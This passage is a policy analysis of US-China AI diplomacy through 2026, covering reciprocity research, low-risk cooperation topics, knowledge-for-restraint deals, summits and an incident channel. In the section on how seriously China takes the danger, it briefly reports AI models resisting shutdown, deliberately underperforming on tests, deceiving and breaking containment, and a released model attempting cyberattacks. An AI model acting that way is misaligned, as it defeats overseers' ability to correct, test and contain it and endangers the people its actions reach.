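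The United States, the Soviet Union and China all reciprocated, and relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". But habit also influenced each country's behavior. A later analysis, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman 1991), describes great-power behavior as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. A rival's officials may therefore carry on as before for some time after a concession, even if their government is willing to respond.

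An unanswered step is weak evidence of hostility. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is willing to reciprocate, and that a willing rival would answer a given step only 40 percent of the time. If an unwilling rival never answers, one unanswered step should lower the leader's estimate to 38 percent, and three should lower it to 18 percent. This is a reason to try small steps instead of one large one, and to stop if the first few go unanswered.

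Researchers disagree about how common reciprocity is. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, Dina Zinnes argued in 1980 that the evidence for it was mixed, although it worked well in experiments. Later studies of the Cold War found that the United States became much less likely to answer friendly Soviet acts during the 1980s. *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (Frank, Obradovich and colleagues, 2018) used a much larger data set and found reciprocity between many pairs of countries. These pairs cooperated more steadily than others and were more likely to punish a lapse, but they eventually went back to cooperating.

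These findings suggest that answering in kind is a sensible policy, but they cannot show that it would work in a race for AI. Countries that already get along may find it easier to reciprocate, and most events in such data are routine diplomacy, where a mistake does little harm.

### Which AI safety topics give little away

For a first step in AI cooperation, the leader wants a topic that matters to both governments and reveals little about how to build stronger models. Two studies each address one of these criteria.

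Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents. They judged the overlap on a risk or policy strong if nearly all the material showed the two countries understanding it the same way, and moderate if there were also important differences. Bucknall and colleagues asked what could go wrong if rivals worked together on four kinds of safety research: verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. The table combines their findings.

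| Topic | What a rival could learn | Overlap in the documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standards for reliable products | Little, if they record what both sides already know | Strong |
| Labels for AI-generated content | Little | Moderate |
| Standards for protecting models from theft | Little, unless they reveal actual defenses | Moderate |
| Ways to verify how much computing power a training run used | Little about the model, but possibly details of chips and data center security | Not assessed |
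| Tests for skill at cyberattacks or weapons design | Potentially a lot | Moderate |

Tests of dangerous abilities are sensitive because a good test has to bring out a model's full ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and is now built into some systems. A rival that learns such techniques can use them to improve its own models. A test of hacking ability may also require knowledge of a country's own networks and their weak points.

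The two sides can still divide this topic into safer and riskier parts. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the governments discuss which dangerous abilities to test for and what level of each should be a red line. They could agree on both without showing each other how they run the tests. Even an agreed list of abilities would be progress, because Chinese tests had so far focused more on politically sensitive content than on threats to national security.

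Siddiqui and colleagues would handle other topics outside government talks. Standards bodies could discuss the reliability of commercial products, companies could work on labeling AI-generated content, and experts could hold unofficial talks on newer ideas, such as rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power. Work on the easier topics could then continue if government talks broke down.

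Common ground can also disappear. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from an executive order by President Biden that the Trump administration has since rescinded. Their study does not measure how much cooperating on a topic would reveal. Both countries recognize the danger of AI-assisted weapons, for instance, but that is one of the riskiest subjects for sharing methods.

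The safest topics are often the least important. Labels on AI-generated images, for example, would do very little to prevent a loss of control, so both G and L are small. Research on verification looks like a better first step, because any larger deal would need verification and the research mostly involves confirming claims rather than discovering new abilities. However, a rival could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

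### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A more ambitious counter-offer would give the laggard some of the leader's technology if the laggard stopped racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this exchange. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects countries and also helps them with civilian nuclear power.

In the model, two states can do research that brings small benefits along the way and might at any moment produce transformative AI. Whoever gets transformative AI first gains a large advantage. New technology sometimes fails when a state first uses it, and the failure hurts both states. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

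The leader is then sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Paying the laggard money can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds. If the leader pays in one lump sum, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in installments, the gap widens until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

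The deal also has no predictable last stage, because neither side knows which discovery will produce transformative AI. The deal works better when that discovery is probably a long way off. As the discovery seems closer, the laggard has fewer future transfers to lose and more to gain from a final attempt to win.

Whether the leader can dissuade its rival depends on the size of the gap and on how valuable ordinary advances in AI are:

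- **If ordinary advances bring small benefits,** a laggard that is far enough behind will not race. It may accept shared technology in return, or simply drop out because it has so little chance of winning.
- **If they bring larger benefits and the stakes of winning are high,** even a distant laggard wants to do research, and a deal is possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. A close laggard would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead would rather keep its discoveries.
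- **If the benefits are very large,** both race whatever the gap.

In one example of the middle case, the two sides can make a deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. The laggard would break the deal if it were only one discovery behind, and the leader would break it if the gap were three or more. A leader that widens its lead before negotiating could therefore lose its reason to share.

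Stafford and Trager also find that a deal can hold without perfect monitoring. A laggard that can do research in secret may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is distant or accidents would do serious harm. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share something on a fixed schedule instead.

The first American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered no help with civilian nuclear technology. The two superpowers added it only after objections from countries that could have built a bomb within about a decade. However, some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, because civilian and weapons programs use much of the same knowledge. That problem would be worse in AI, where a method that makes a model better at medicine may also make it better at hacking.

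The United States probably could not dissuade China from trying to lead just by being ahead, because the gap in released models is small and ordinary advances in AI are already valuable to China's economy. The two countries might still make an exchange if the gap is in the middle range, but China would have to give up its attempt to lead in return for technology it already gets partly from published research and from copying American models. The United States would need to protect its methods much better before it could offer them in return for restraint.

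## China's AI proposals and the American replies

China's main public proposals on AI since 2023 mostly call for shared principles and international institutions, with the United Nations at the center. None includes an offer to slow AI development in return for American technology or anything else. The most specific measure the two governments have agreed on, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, was an American idea. So the United States has had to judge few Chinese offers with definite terms.

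### Principles, then a meeting in Geneva

On October 18, 2023, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing. It called for technology to manage AI's risks and supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes it in a collection of encouraging Chinese statements. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.)

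The initiative, China's first major proposal on AI governance, addressed safety but also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a plain reference to American chip controls. Washington had tightened those controls the day before, although Xi's officials had presumably written most of the text by then.

Two weeks later both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which describes many of AI's risks as international and calls for cooperation on them. That November President Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans concentrated on misuse of AI, including misuse by China, while the Chinese criticized American restrictions on their AI industry. According to Geopolitechs, some Americans complained in private that China had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the meeting barely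 touched on the risks of frontier models. In public, the United States called the talks "candid and constructive" and China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

China seemed to want a second round of AI talks. Its account of an August 2024 meeting between its top diplomat, Wang Yi, and the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, pointed to one, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. None took place while Biden was president. That November, the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

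That month Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the agreement to the Geneva talks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the talks' results modest overall.

### A new organization

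In July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, China proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. Premier Li Qiang asked governments to agree on a framework for governing AI "as soon as possible". Three days earlier, the White House had published an AI action plan that included a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, so Washington was unlikely to join. The Trump administration also had little enthusiasm for reviving the Geneva talks, and for most of the next year it negotiated with China over chips and computing power instead.

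China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China presented the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI, so that a few American companies would not dominate the technology. The same month, Xi told that year's Shanghai conference that governments had to keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control".

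### The Beijing summit of May 2026

The first public sign that official talks would resume came from Washington on April 24, 2026, when a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda for President Trump's visit to Beijing. As late as May 7, China's foreign ministry said it had no information about this. After the visit of May 13 to 15, the ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

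Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, and might begin in four to eight weeks. China's announcement gave no agenda, and Beijing never confirmed his timetable. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments signed nothing on AI in May and did not hold a session until September.

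Chinese experts published more detailed ideas than their government did, though these were not official policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow projects, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint rehearsals for an AI emergency, and a way to communicate about incidents. She worried that a country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to bring Britain, France and Russia into the agreement on nuclear weapons. He also wanted China and the United States to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, because he thought a total ban was unachievable.

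Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models, on two conditions. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into reviews and risk assessments that the United States alone had defined, and that governments should not use safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models. The second condition conflicts with Bessent's main aim, because China's leading models are mostly open-weight and the surest way to keep such models from terrorists is not to release them.

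### Washington proposes incident alerts

On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The next day Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. The two remarks, both reported in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), are compatible because Amodei's essay had also called for chip controls on China.

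A few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterward that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussion as part of trade consultations. Both men are economic officials, so either could easily raise chips in the same conversation as safety. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week.

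Trump was saying something quite different in public. On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On September 24, the morning of his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Hours later Xi stood next to him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

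The two governments announced the results as the visit ended. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The governments set up a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November. The White House added that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still called it AI.

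Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or how much it would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. China still seemed pleased with the outcome, judging by its description of the dialogue in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's working groups could stop disputes from escalating, although the summit had produced no major breakthrough.

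### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centers outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19, with the chip dispute still unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

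The American and Chinese accounts of what they agreed on differ.

| Source | What it reports on AI |
| --- | --- |
| Trump, to NBC | Both leaders think it is good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but they did not define them |
| Trump, to Fox News | Both leaders support safety regulations and will work on reasonable rules |
| Bessent, to CNBC the next day | Both leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved |
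| Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency | Xi called for closer communication about AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control |

The NBC remarks come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the Fox remarks from News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), and Bessent's from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Xinhua account, which mentions neither minimum guardrails nor an agreement on military AI.

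Xi may have agreed to more than his officials chose to publish. Or Trump and Bessent, who both had reasons to bring home an achievement, may have described a friendly conversation as an agreement. Until Beijing confirms the military understanding, the United States should treat it as Bessent's description of Xi's view, not as a Chinese commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer or a program made a decision.

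It is also unclear whether the round of the AI dialogue planned for November took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions it. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Which offers depend on China being behind

Some of China's proposals and requests depend much more on its position than others do. The table lists the incident channel, which China accepted but did not propose, under technical exchange.

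| Offer or request | Would China make it if it were ahead? | Cost to China | Can the United States check it? | Connection to chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General principles | Probably | Almost none | There is nothing to check | The 2023 text objects to controls |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Probably, in another form | Some money and effort | It can see what the organization does, but membership is not a limit on China's AI | Indirect |
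| Technical exchange | Uncertain | Small so far | Partly | None stated |
| Relief from chip controls | No | None, since China gains | Yes, from sales | Chips are the whole request |

China repeated its general principles in 2023, 2025 and 2026, while its models were catching up with American ones. The repetition means very little here, because a country can call for cooperation as easily when it is close behind as when it is far behind.

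If China were ahead, it would probably still want to lead an international organization, as the United States has often done, but it might be less eager to share its best technology. The organization also helps China in its dispute over chips. Pakistan, a founding member of the organization, warned at the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg takes this as criticism of American export controls.

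Technical exchange is the most useful of these for judging China's intentions, but China's agreement to it would be weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is sincere, and that 90 percent of sincere rivals and 80 percent of insincere ones would accept an incident channel. China's acceptance would then raise the estimate only to 33 percent. An insincere trailing rival also has reason to accept, since it will probably receive more alerts than it sends.

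How China uses the channel would be much more informative. Suppose half of sincere rivals but only a tenth of insincere ones would promptly report a serious accident caused by one of their models. A report from China would then raise the estimated probability that it is sincere from 30 to 68 percent, and silence after an accident would lower it to 19 percent. The United States could sometimes detect an unreported accident, because AI accidents can spread to other countries, as OpenAI's did last summer. China can apply the same test to Washington, which will probably have the first embarrassing accident to report.

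Chip relief is the clearest case of a request that depends on position, since China would have no reason to ask for American chips if it had the best ones. But China doesn't seem to want every chip it can get. The best one it can buy under license is the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. According to an account from Fudan University, Trump said after the May summit that China had chosen not to approve purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. Stan found that the licensed chips were still not reaching China in September, and in November Bessent reported few Chinese orders.

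If that is right, an American offer of more H200s in return for safety commitments would get the United States very little. China would presumably offer more for the most advanced chips or an end to the controls, but granting either would be much more dangerous. But Bessent has a motive to make Chinese demand look weak, because weak demand suggests that his government's controls are not reducing Nvidia's sales much.

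So far China has not made safety talks conditional on chips. Xi asked for looser controls in September but agreed to the incident channel anyway, and two months later the H200 was still the best chip his country could buy. He also met Trump three days after the new restrictions and again called for closer communication on AI. This is mildly encouraging, but China gives up so little by talking that refusing to talk would hardly be a threat. China might well make chips a condition once the United States asks for a larger concession, such as a limit on training.

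### How seriously China takes the danger

The best evidence that Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI is a safety framework written for domestic use. TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, published a new version in September 2026. According to MIRI, the framework describes AI as improving itself at an accelerating pace and raises the question of whether its development might go beyond human control. It lists deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models and covers reports of models resisting shutdown, deliberately doing badly on tests and breaking out of containment.

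The framework describes much the same risks that American researchers emphasize, and it was written to guide China's own industry rather than to address foreigners. But it is not legally binding, and describing a risk is far easier than slowing AI development to avoid it.

China has binding rules on AI. Companies must file their models with regulators and control what the models produce, and separate rules cover AI services that imitate people. Many Chinese experts think this makes their system more complete than the American one, and some ask why the United States should lead the discussion on safety when it has no basic federal law on AI. American experts reply that California has a law on frontier AI, SB 53, and that federal agencies already apply older laws to AI.

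The Chinese rules show that Beijing is willing to burden its own companies. They are weaker evidence that it fears superintelligence, because most of them deal with content, privacy, copyright and similar problems. Controlling what chatbots say also helps the Communist Party control political speech, so the government would want some of these rules even if it thought AI was safe.

China set up its own AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who has called for attention to "existential risks" from AI. Another, Yi Zeng, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Both men seem sincere, but neither decides how fast Chinese companies train models, and a government can appoint worried scientists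 without taking their advice.

Senior Chinese politicians use milder language. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. MIRI selected statements like these for its memo to encourage American policymakers, and did not weigh them against Chinese policies that speed up AI.

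The record of Chinese companies is less reassuring. The British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot released the model anyway. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, graded seven AI companies on safety and gave its only two F grades to the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The grades are more than a year old. They also relied heavily on public disclosures, so they may undervalue safety work that Chinese companies report only to their regulators, though a foreign government cannot rely on work it never sees.

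China's policy on open models could provide a better test. If Beijing ordered its labs to keep the weights of their most dangerous models private, it would give up some of the foreign users it is trying to attract. It would also be limiting its own program without waiting for an American concession, and outsiders could easily see whether the labs obeyed.

Failing to give such an order does not prove indifference to safety, because people who care about security disagree over open models. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend the company against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the team. It used an open Chinese model instead.

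The proposals also have diplomatic uses. Xi's promise at the White House to keep AI under human control closely matched what speakers told the Security Council a day earlier. Roytburg thinks it let Beijing look like the responsible power while Trump rejected new rules. That is a reason to give the promise little weight, but not to assume it was insincere, since a government that really feared AI would also want credit for saying so.

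This evidence makes it likely that some Chinese officials and many of their scientific advisers take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. There is no comparable evidence that the Chinese government would make a real sacrifice to prevent it.

### How China sees American motives

Some Chinese observers distrust Washington's motives, much as some American officials doubt China's offers. They think Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. They also believe that once the United States has a strategic technology, it tries to stop others from getting it, or at least to slow them down.

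Events since 2023 fit this theory poorly. The Biden administration opened talks on AI while tightening chip controls. Under the theory, Washington should have been eager to negotiate in 2025, when Chinese and American models were trading places at the top of some rankings, but the Trump administration showed little interest. The change of president explains this better than the size of the lead does. In November 2026, the United States restricted chips and discussed guardrails within the same week.

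The return to talks in 2026 could support either side. Mythos had just shown how powerful American models were, and if the theory were right, this should have made Washington less interested in a deal. But Amodei said China might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos, so an American official could also have concluded that the lead was about to disappear.

A Chinese official who believes the theory can also treat almost anything the United States does as evidence for it, because talks and restrictions both look like ways to hold China back. Dulles interpreted Soviet behavior in much the same way. American statements encourage this reading of American policy. The day after Bessent returned from Shenzhen with an agreement on military AI, he said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

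The United States has its own reasons to want Chinese restraint. If Washington makes American labs wait for a safety review before they release a model, Chinese labs can use the delay to catch up, unless they face similar reviews. Geopolitechs therefore expects American officials to press China to adopt such reviews. It also expects them to want China to match American limits on who can use the most dangerous models. Both requests would protect the American lead and make the world safer.

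Chinese observers have other objections that do not depend on this theory:

- **Inspections could be a cover for spying.** A thorough evaluation of a frontier model may need access to its weights, code and training data. Some Chinese experts fear that American evaluators would use that access to study Chinese companies and government data.
- **The United States may not keep its word.** Congress or a later president could abandon a deal. Some Chinese analysts also worry that a future administration could use China's own concessions as evidence that it was not complying.
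- **A two-country deal could offend China's partners.** China presents itself as a voice for developing countries and prefers to work through the UN. An exclusive arrangement with Washington would undercut both.

The concern about American promises is the commitment problem from the laggard's side, and China has some grounds for it. Biden's government held one round of AI talks, and Trump's let the subject drop for more than a year. The worry about spying is also reasonable, because the CIA used the inspections in Iraq to spy. So if China refused to let evaluators examine its models, that would not prove it planned to cheat.

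Some Chinese officials also doubt that the United States controls its own labs well enough. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side had raised this concern, and that both governments wanted to be able to manage a crisis that crossed borders. The concern gives China a selfish and fairly convincing reason to want the incident channel, since the worst publicly known accidents so far have involved American models.

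Both sides have been willing to talk despite their distrust. Edelman, a participant in long-running unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest, not trust. Xiao (2026) similarly argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

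### No public offer of a verified pause

China appears to have made no public offer of a pause that inspectors could verify. MIRI's memo, last updated on October 13, 2026, cites none, even though MIRI wants an international halt and was looking for encouraging signs from China. The closest examples it cites are Zhang's remark about a stop button and Yi Zeng's signature on the open letter, but Zhang proposed no agreement under which anyone would press the button, and Yi was speaking for himself. China could have made an offer in private, or since October, but nothing it has published about the Washington and Shenzhen summits suggests that it did.

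Neither China nor the American government has publicly offered the other a verified pause, so the debate over whether to trust a Chinese offer to stop is hypothetical for now. Amodei wants a global one, but he does not speak for Washington, and Trump has said repeatedly that regulation would help China win. Because Washington has made no public offer, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether China would refuse one.

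If Washington did ask, verification would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. Chinese experts worry about inspections that require access to a model, but they also recognize that promises are hard to check without it. Measuring only the computing power used for training could avoid part of this problem, but it would reveal how short of chips China is, which Beijing may be just as reluctant to show.
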